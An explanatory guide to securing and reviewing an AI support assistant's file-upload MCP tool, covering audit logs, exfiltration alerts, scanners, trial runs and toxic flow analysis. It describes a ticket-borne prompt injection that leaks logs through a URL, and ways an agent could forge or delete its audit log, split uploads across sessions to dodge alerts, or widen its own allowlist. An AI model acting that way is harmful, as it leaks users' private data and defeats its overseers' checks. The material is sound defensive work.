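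Writing log entries at a fixed rate makes a gap easy to notice. Ma and Tsudik thought this would waste the machine's resources, so they proposed merging all the signatures into one that covers the whole log instead. For `send_file`, a "still running" entry every hour adds only 8,760 entries a year. If the log server raises an alarm whenever an hourly entry fails to arrive, the company learns of a gap within about an hour.

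### Keeping the agent out of the log

The agent must not be able to write to the log, directly or through another tool. If it has a shell and the log is an ordinary file on the same disk, it can append a false entry, and the chain will protect that entry as well as it protects the true ones. Even without an attack, an agent whose user asks it to free disk space might reasonably delete the log because it is a large old file that nobody seems to use.

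The logging process should run under its own account, outside the agent's sandbox. The audit log also has to be stored outside /srv/app/logs, because that directory is on the allowlist and a log kept there could be sent to the vendor.

The log includes some text written by the agent, because the model chooses the path and the case number. The software should store these values as separate, escaped fields. Otherwise, the text after a line break in a file name could look like a second entry.

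### Alerts for one call and totals for a session

People are unlikely to read a whole audit log, so software has to check every entry and pass a few on to them. The security team should receive these entries as well as the administrator who runs the assistant, because that administrator may have widened the allowlist. Users could also get a weekly message listing the files that the assistant sent for them, and to which cases. It would take a minute to read, and users are the people most likely to notice a wrong case number.

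The simplest alert looks at one call, for example any upload over 10 MB. This misses a large leak in small pieces. In the made-up session below, the assistant uploads 40 different logs of 2.4 MB each, and no single call reaches an alert level:

| Measure | Largest value in one call | Whole session | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent | 2.4 MB | 96 MB | 10 MB |
| Different files | 1 | 40 | 5 |
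| Lines with possible email addresses | 15 | 600 | 50 |
| Refused calls | 1 | 6 | 3 |

If bᵢ is the amount of data in call i and B is the limit, the single-call alert tests whether bᵢ > B, while the session alert tests whether

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > B.

The second test would have raised an alarm at the fifth upload, when the total reached 12 MB. The harness can also hold further uploads at that point until someone investigates, which limits the leak to about an eighth of its full size.

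An agent could get around a session total by starting a new session for every upload, so the company should also keep daily totals for each user and each support case. Some alerts will be false alarms. For example, a vendor investigating an intermittent fault may well ask for a month of logs, and a person can then raise the limit for that case. The company has to set the alert levels from its own records, because a normal daily total for one support team would be alarming for another.

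Totals only help detect bulk transfers, however. A 12-character database password is too small to change them noticeably, so finding it requires inspecting the content before the upload.

### Can language models investigate leaks?

After an alert, somebody has to read the surrounding log entries and work out what happened. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models do this with operating-system logs, which list the files each program opens and the connections it makes.

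Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios. The researchers recorded 25 on their own virtual machines and took 26 from OpTC, a large public dataset from the US defence research agency DARPA. The models had four tasks: separating real attacks from false alarms, finding ways an attacker had arranged to keep access, finding moves to other machines, and finding stolen data. For stolen data, a model had to name the file and the time it left. The seven thefts used routes including HTTPS, cloud storage, DNS and a USB stick.

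Raw system logs can be enormous, with more than a million lines for a few minutes of activity on Windows. The researchers therefore also converted them into a compact form in which each line gives a program, an action and the file or connection it affected. The models read this in chunks of 400 lines. Adding up the results for both sets of scenarios gives:

| Model | Thefts found, out of 7 | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
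|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 18 | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 37 | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 5 | 38% |

The models did better at this than at the other three tasks. Anand and colleagues report false-positive rates of at most 0.09 per cent for stolen data, but they divide by the number of log lines, nearly all of which have nothing to do with a theft. Over about 112 minutes of logs, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised a false alarm about every three minutes, and GPT-5 raised one about every 37 minutes. Even GPT-5's rate would be a lot for a team that watches hundreds of machines.

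The ranking is based on only seven thefts, so it could easily change, and newer models have appeared since. When the researchers changed the chunk size, they found performance "fairly stable" overall, but detection of data theft varied. Both Gemini models found all five thefts in the laboratory scenarios with 400-line chunks, but only two with 200-line chunks. With 800 or 1,600 lines, Flash found three and Pro two. Short chunks may do worse because they separate reading a file from sending it, a weakness they share with single-call alerts, but that doesn't explain why chunks longer than 400 lines also did worse.

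GPT-5 mini detected data theft much better when the prompt described common ways of stealing data and told the model to ignore temporary and system files. Its F1 score, which combines missed thefts and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result, rose from 0.12 to 0.62. However, the researchers refined this prompt by studying false alarms from some of the same laboratory scenarios, so part of the gain may not carry over to new logs.

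To find out why models raise false alarms, Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models raised, none of them about stolen data. In 18, the models relied heavily on names. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, treated the name of a harmless scheduled task, "clear_logs", as the most damning evidence. Most other false alarms came from only one or two models, so the researchers suggest combining several models. GPT-5 and both Gemini models each found all seven thefts, so requiring any two of these three to agree would still have caught them all.

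The benchmark didn't include attackers who try to deceive the model. But file names and case titles in an audit log can come from strangers, which exposes a model that reads them to prompt injection. A model that reviews the log should therefore have no tools that can send or delete anything, and it shouldn't be able to close an alert without a person's approval.

Each entry in the `send_file` audit log records the file, the recipient and the approver, so the model doesn't have to infer an upload from hundreds of system calls, as it does in AuditBench. It is harder to judge whether the upload belonged to the user's task, and AuditBench doesn't test that.

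### What standards record by default

Many companies already collect operating data through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still marked as in development in the 2026 version, defines the fields for a call to a model. It requires the operation type and the provider, as well as the model name and conversation ID if available, and recommends recording the number of tokens.

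Software records the messages only if someone turns that option on. They include the arguments and results of tool calls, so a default record of the model call contains neither the path nor the address that the model wrote. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive information, which is a good reason for the default. Recording them would also store whole conversations to get two short fields. It is better to leave the option off and have the harness write the entry described above, with the same conversation identifier so that an investigator can connect it to the record of the model call.

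### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. After a postponement in 2026, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I, which covers products under existing EU safety laws.

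Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system, according to the guide by aai-institute. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* notes that providers must also explain to these organisations how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and give authorities access on request.

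An assistant that only sends application logs to a vendor is probably not a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. One that screens job applicants would be, and if it could also upload their files, its provider would have to decide whether those uploads count as events it must record. Article 12 doesn't mention canonical paths, content hashes or final destinations, so a log could meet its general wording and still not show which applicant's file was sent where.

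## How should such a tool be reviewed before it is used?

A reviewer should trace the data from every file the tool opens to every connection it makes, then run the tool with fake secrets and record what data leaves. The approval should cover one version of the tool and one set of companion tools, because a change to either can create a new way for data to leave. A directory listing can't replace this review because it provides little evidence about whether the tool leaks.

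### Who reviews, and what they can see

The tool's maintainer can read the source and every proposed change to it, so they are the best person to notice a weakened path check. But the maintainer of `send_file` doesn't know that a customer keeps a database password in `/srv/app/config`, or which other tools the customer's assistant has.

The operator who installs the tool does know these things. Dartmouth College tells its staff to treat every connector as a new data flow and evaluate it on its own merits. But an operator can read the code only if the author publishes it, and can't inspect what a remote server does with the data it receives.

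Operators can also look up known flaws, though the databases are hard to search. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes a search for "MCP" in the US National Vulnerability Database that returned 116 entries, 35 of which concerned open-source MCP servers. The paper's full collection had 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers, so that search alone would have missed about a third of the vulnerabilities.

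The people who run a tool directory receive submissions from many developers and can check those developers' identities. They have no access to the operator's files or policy, and they don't know which other tools the operator will install.

### What the directories check

As of November 2026, the two largest AI companies' directories and the official MCP registry had quite different rules:

| | Anthropic's directory | OpenAI's directory | Official MCP registry |
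|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Gives contact details; needs no proof of domain ownership | Must verify a personal or business identity | Must prove control of a GitHub account or domain |
| Checks before listing | Automatic scan for policy compliance | Tool definitions and test cases | Ownership of the name and format of the entry |
| Developer's own statements | Control of every endpoint, compliance with the policy | Reasons for each tool's labels, privacy policy | What the server does |
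| After listing | Ongoing reviews | Regular comparison of tool definitions | Removal of malware, spam and broken servers |

Anthropic lists a server that passes the scan as a "Community" connector. Anthropic's reviewers try out each tool only if the company selects the server for the "Verified" label, which it does for servers that look especially useful. Anthropic warns that even verification "isn't a security audit" and that the developer can change the tools afterwards.

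Two rules in Anthropic's (2026) directory policy are relevant to `send_file`. The first is that software must not extract data from user-generated or uploaded files. This could rule out many file tools, although logs written by an application may fall outside it. The second is that developers must verify that they own or control every endpoint their software connects to. `send_file(path, url)` can't meet this rule because the model can supply anyone's address. A version that uploads only to the vendor could meet it if the vendor published the tool. Much of this depends on the developer's word, since developers warrant under Anthropic's directory terms that their software complies.

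OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* call for more evidence about the publisher and the tool definitions. OpenAI verifies the publisher's identity, imports the definitions from the running server and asks the developer to justify each label. It may also scan or manually review the server, and it rejects submissions whose test cases fail. It accepts only servers on a public domain, so a `send_file` that runs on the company's own machine can't be listed.

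The official Model Context Protocol registry stores only a description of each server and where to get it, and leaves code scanning to package registries and other directories. The project advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" and doesn't remove servers for having security vulnerabilities. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describe a 2026 flaw in the registry's ownership check that let container images through unchecked whenever the upstream registry was limiting requests. The software treated "couldn't check" as "passed", much as the reference filesystem server mishandled a refused link.

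A listing can therefore be decent evidence of who published a tool, but it is poor evidence that the tool's path check works, because none of these rules requires anyone to test that check.

### What the labels mean

MCP lets an author attach four yes-or-no labels, called annotations, to each tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained them in a March post on the project's blog:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool doesn't change its environment. The default is false.
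- `destructiveHint`: its changes may destroy something, as opposed to adding something. The default is true.
- `idempotentHint`: the client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments. The default is false.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside parties. The default is true.

Annotations are the tool author's own statements, and a dishonest author can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. The specification therefore tells clients to distrust annotations unless they trust the server. The default values describe the riskiest case, though clients vary in how strictly they apply them.

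Honest labels can mislead too, because none of the four covers whether a tool can disclose private data:

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `openWorldHint` | Can it send private data out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log reader | true | false | Not by itself |
| Web page reader | true | true | Yes, in the URL |
| `send_file` | false | true | Yes, in the request body |

Claude can run read-only tools without asking about each call. A web page reader is correctly labeled read-only because it changes nothing on the websites it visits, but it could still send a password in a URL without asking the user. A reviewer checking for leaks has to look first at `openWorldHint`, which indicates whether a tool may interact with external systems.

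The meaning of the label `destructiveHint` depends on the directory. An upload adds a file to a support case and deletes nothing, so it isn't destructive in the protocol's sense. OpenAI counts anything irreversible as destructive, including a message the sender can't recall, so the label should be true for `send_file` in its directory. True is the better setting in every directory, because nobody can recall a log that the vendor has already read.

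Many authors don't label their tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one once. Only 195 started, and 58.8 per cent of their 2,766 tools had no annotations. Of these servers, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. Directories can require labels, and in a help page from April 2026 Anthropic attributed 30 per cent of its rejections to missing ones. But somebody has to examine the tool to check that a label is true.

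### Tracing the code

Security reviewers call the places where data enters a program "sources" and the places where it can do harm "sinks". For a tool like `send_file` they would work through the code like this:

1. List the sources: the arguments the model supplies, the files the code opens, and any environment variables or settings it reads.
2. List the sinks: HTTP requests, DNS lookups, programs the tool starts, and libraries that report errors or usage statistics.
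3. Follow each source forward through variables and function calls until it reaches a sink or the code discards it. Note every check on the way.
4. Ask whether the program can get around each check, for example after an error, on a retry or when a setting is missing.
5. Start again from each sink and work backwards, to catch data that nobody expected to find there.

Suppose the company is reviewing version 2.3.1 of `send_file`. The obvious path runs from the file through a compression library to an HTTP POST. The reviewer finds a second path by working backwards from the other sinks. When an upload fails, an error-reporting library sends the tool author's monitoring service a report that includes the first lines of the file. The author probably added this to fix bugs faster, but it sends part of a private file to a company that isn't on the destination allowlist. A reviewer who checked only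 the upload function would have missed it.

The tool's description wouldn't have revealed this either. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines mismatches between tool descriptions and code, and notes that they can come from outdated documentation or incomplete disclosure, without bad intent.

### How far to trust a scanner

Reading code by hand is slow, so most operators will want a scanner to do it for them. The evidence suggests using the scanner to decide which code to read first.

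In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) searched the source code of 14,353 servers from the official registry for 31 suspicious patterns. In 191 servers (1.33 per cent), the scanner flagged code that fetches an address without validating it, the weakness behind server-side request forgery. Kraishan checked 42 of these alerts by hand and found that 30 were real, which lowers the estimate to 0.95 per cent. Only 7 of 42 command-injection alerts were real, because the scanner could find a suspicious line but couldn't tell whether untrusted input reached it.

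Across all seven kinds of problem, 56 per cent of the checked alerts were real. That average gives rare and common problems equal weight. Weighting each problem by the number of servers it affected raises the figure to about 68 per cent, which is a better guide to what an operator would find.

The scanner may have missed problems in thousands of files. Kraishan also read 120 of the roughly 244,000 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and 2 of them (1.7 per cent) had a real problem. If the 120 were typical, the scanner missed a problem in roughly 4,000 files, which is close to the 4,719 alerts it raised in total. This estimate is based on only two misses, so the number could be anywhere from about 1,200 to 14,000. The scanner also had no pattern for path traversal, so the census gives no rate for the kind of flaw that let requests leave the reference filesystem server's allowed directories.

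*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports much better precision. Its scanner flagged 377 servers, and a check of 41 of them confirmed 37. Its standard was easier to meet, since a finding counted as real if an argument reached a dangerous call unchecked, whether or not anyone could exploit it. Afsar cites research by Chen and colleagues on MCPZoo, a collection of 37,288 runnable servers, in which a manual check confirmed fewer than half of the sampled scanner alerts.

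These studies used different scanners on different servers, so their figures can't be used to rank the products. Kraishan makes the same point about published vulnerability rates, such as the 7.2 per cent an earlier study found among 1,899 servers. Differences between these rates may reflect the scanners as much as the servers.

Some researchers test running servers. According to Afsar, *Exposed by Design* (2026) covers 414 servers on the public internet and reports 68 flaws serious enough to disclose. Fewer than 68 servers may have been vulnerable, because one server can have several flaws.

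A clean scan of `send_file` shouldn't shorten the review, because a scanner would treat the two most important lines, the one that opens a file and the one that sends it, as ordinary code. The tool is also small enough for a person to read in an afternoon.

### Running the tool with marker files

A trial run can catch what a code reader overlooked, including the behaviour of libraries nobody read. The reviewer sets up a disposable virtual machine with no real credentials and puts a different random string, a marker, in each file. All network traffic, including DNS queries, goes to a recording server that stands in for the vendor and every other host. If a marker appears in the recorded traffic, the reviewer knows which file it came from.

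| Test | What the recorder should receive |
|---|---|
| Upload an allowed log | One request to the vendor's host, with that log's marker |
| Request a file outside the log directory | Nothing |
| Make the vendor's host answer with an error | No request to any other host |
| Make the vendor's host redirect to a second host | Nothing at the second host |
| Start the tool and leave it idle for a day | Nothing |

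The third test would expose the error reporter in version 2.3.1. The recorder has to decrypt HTTPS, so the virtual machine must accept the recorder's certificate. The reviewer should decompress the traffic before searching it. A tool can also encrypt or re-encode a marker, so it helps to compare the amount of data sent with the size of the log and to treat any connection to an unexpected host as a failure, whatever it contains.

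The reviewer may need a test account at the vendor to run the server, because 53 of Afsar's 400 servers wouldn't run without credentials.

A trial run shows only what the tool did that day. If a tool misbehaves in a share p of calls, n independent test calls miss the problem with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault affects one call in a hundred at random, a test of 100 calls will miss it 37 per cent of the time, and it takes 299 calls to bring that below 5 per cent. A tool designed to deceive can be harder to catch, for example if it works normally until a certain date. Reading the code can reveal such a condition even if no test would trigger it, so a reviewer needs to both test the tool and read its code.

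### Why approval expires

In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that an update to postmark-mcp, a package for sending email through the Postmark service, had made it secretly copy every message to an outside address. Earlier versions had sent mail as described, so an operator could have thoroughly reviewed and correctly approved one of them and still leaked every email after the next automatic update.

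MCP servers change often. Kraishan compared the registry entries of 8,900 servers that had published more than one version and found that 40.6 per cent had changed their description or destination at least once while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these servers had only rewritten a description, perhaps to fix a typo. The 370 servers (4.2 per cent) that moved to a different host matter more, since their users' data now goes somewhere else. Kraishan assumes that most of those moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

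Another study that Afsar cites found a lower rate of change. Over 89 days, descriptions changed on only 8.6 per cent of all 19,099 servers. Kraishan's data covers eleven months, and the 3,242 servers with a changed description are 15 per cent of the whole registry, so the two results are closer than they first appear.

OpenAI's directory regularly fetches each server's tool definitions and holds back a changed definition until it passes automated checks. This improves on a single review, but OpenAI keeps only the definition, and changes to the server's code take effect at once. A remote email server could add a secret recipient without changing its tools' names, descriptions or labels, and the comparison would find no difference.

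For a local tool, the operator can prevent silent updates by pinning it to one exact version and checking its hash. The libraries it uses need pinning too, because an unpinned library can change while the tool's version number stays the same. Docker (2025) ties each MCP server that it builds for its catalogue to a specific Git commit, so an operator can find the code behind a release. However, a company that had pinned the reference filesystem server before July 2025 would have kept both of its flaws, so new versions need a prompt review. The reviewer only has to read what changed.

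Operators can't pin the code of a remote server, but they can save its tool definitions and host name and, if either changes, block the server until someone has reviewed the change. Kraishan recommends that client software do this automatically. Anthropic says that when a provider changes its listing in Anthropic's directory, users' existing connections keep the old address.

The company's own policy can change too, usually because somebody adds a host in a hurry. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes a simple remedy, which its developers are still trying out. They keep each project's list of extra domains in a file beside the code, so a colleague sees a new domain in a merge request before it takes effect, which wouldn't happen if an engineer added it only on their own laptop. The company could keep the directory allowlist and the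 approved tool hashes in the same place. If the agent can write to that repository, a person needs to approve changes to these files, or the agent could widen its own limits.

### Two approved tools can leak together

The company might approve a log reader in March because it has no network access, and a web page reader in June because it can't open files. Both decisions are correct, but from June on, an assistant with both tools can read a log and put its contents in a URL. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports a similar finding from July 2026 by the security company Novee that individually sound decisions can combine into a leak.

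Toxic flow analysis looks for such combinations. The reviewer, or a program, goes through these steps:

1. List every tool the agent can use in one session, including those built into the harness.
2. Mark each tool that brings in text from strangers, each that reads private data and each that can send data out.
3. Connect the tools whose output can reach another tool's input. Without a data-flow rule, every tool connects to every other through the model.
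4. Look for a route from a stranger's text to private data and on to an outside recipient.
5. Break each route by removing a tool, narrowing it or requiring approval at the last step.

For the support assistant, the result might look like this:

| Tool | Text from strangers | Private data | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reader | Yes | Yes | No |
| Log reader | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web page reader | Yes | No | To any host |
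| `send_log` | No | Yes | To the company's own account |

A stranger could file a ticket that instructs the assistant to read a log and then visit a page whose URL contains what it found. Removing the web page reader would stop the assistant from sending data to arbitrary hosts, though it could still send data to one known recipient through `send_log`.

An agent with r tools that read private data and s tools that can send data has r × s pairs to consider. Adding one more sending tool to an agent with 12 reading tools creates 12 new pairs that earlier reviews could not have covered. The review of a new tool therefore has to include the tools already installed.

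The analysis finds possible leak routes, most of which will never leak data. Nearly any useful assistant has some, so the method can produce a long list of warnings. It also depends on the marks in step 2, which MCP's annotations don't supply because none of the four identifies private data. Developers have proposed new annotations, including a set for trust and sensitivity from GitHub and OpenAI. In July 2026, which annotations to add was still among the open questions listed for MCP's Tool Annotations Interest Group.

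Until then, operators can add their own marks. Willison (2025) recommended a scheme by Tim Kellogg that colours a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action, so that an agent can avoid mixing the two. The scheme is quick to apply, but `send_file` would need both colours if its replies included text that a stranger could write. The colours also can't show how tightly a tool's destination is restricted.

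### Should one tool both read and send?

Some reviewers would refuse any tool that can open a file and transmit it, because it combines two of the three elements of the lethal trifecta in a single call. Others would split it into a reader and a sender. A third option is to keep both functions in one tool but tightly limit what it can do.

Splitting the tool makes each part simpler to read and test, lets an administrator grant one without the other, and makes the labels more accurate. Anthropic's directory requires a related split and rejects any single tool that accepts both safe HTTP methods such as GET and unsafe ones such as POST. That rule doesn't settle this dispute, because it separates fetching from changing, and `send_file` would pass since it uses only POST.

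The advantage of combining file reading and sending in one tool is that the same code has access to both the file and the recipient. It can check that a particular log may go to a particular account, and it can show the user both in one prompt. With separate tools, the sender receives a block of text and can't reliably determine its source unless the harness tracks labels. The contents also pass through the model on the way.

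Refusing the combined tool makes sense if the agent doesn't need to upload anything. If it does, people will probably get the same result by giving it a general file reader and a general HTTP client, which is worse than the combined tool.

The best argument against combining file reading and sending in one tool is that a dishonest author gets access to the files and the network at the same time. But `send_log` can be one tool for the model and still run as two separate processes. The first can read the log directory but has no network access. The second can reach the vendor's host but can't open any files. The first passes a copy of the approved log to the second through a small program that the company wrote itself, which checks the log against the case. Malicious code in the first process then can't send data over the network, and malicious code in the second receives only logs that the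 company has already cleared for the vendor.

One narrow tool is better for the support assistant. Two processes are worth using if an outside author wrote the code, but a company that wrote the tool itself can probably use one process in a tight sandbox. An office assistant that sends many kinds of file to many people needs separate tools and data-flow rules to connect them, because a narrow tool for each combination of file type and recipient would soon become unmanageable.

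### Reviewing `send_file`

The review of version 2.3.1 produces eleven findings:

| | Finding | How the reviewer found it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model can name any file | Code | Accept a log's name and open it beneath /srv/app/logs, with the kernel enforcing the limit |
| 2 | The model can name any address | Code | Accept a case number and take the host and account from the configuration |
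| 3 | The HTTP library follows redirects | Trial run | Turn redirects off |
| 4 | Failed uploads send lines of the file to the author | Code, confirmed by the trial run | Remove the error reporter |
| 5 | A password in an allowed log reaches the vendor | Trial run | Scan for known secrets and stop the application from logging them |
| 6 | The log can change between approval and upload | Code | Upload the private copy that the user approved |
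| 7 | The server runs outside the sandbox with the administrator's rights | Installation | Give it its own account and sandbox, with one readable directory and one host |
| 8 | Only the tool records its uploads | Code | Have the harness write an entry before each upload |
| 9 | The description reads "Sends a file", and there are no annotations | Tool definition | Name the directory and recipient; set `readOnlyHint` to false and the destructive and open-world hints to true |
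| 10 | The tool installs the latest version of its libraries | Package file | Pin exact versions and hashes |
| 11 | The assistant also has a web page reader that can reach any host | Toxic flow analysis | Remove it, or move it to a session without private data |

Findings 1 to 4 and 11 should block approval, because each lets private data reach someone the company hasn't approved. Of these, a busy reviewer would be most tempted to accept the error reporter, since so many programs have one. Finding 5 should also block approval if the application's logs are known to contain passwords.

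Finding 7 is the one to fix first, though it looks minor next to these. A sandbox with one readable directory and one reachable host would have contained most of the damage from findings 1 to 4 while the tool's author worked on the code. Only the company can fix finding 11, which isn't a fault in `send_file`, because neither the tool's author nor any tool directory could have known about the web page reader.

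The author then publishes the redesigned tool as `send_log`, and the reviewer reads the changes and repeats every trial run with new markers. If the recorder receives only the approved log, the company commits that version's hash, the allowlists and the list of the assistant's other tools to its repository. Any merge request that changes one of these reopens the review.
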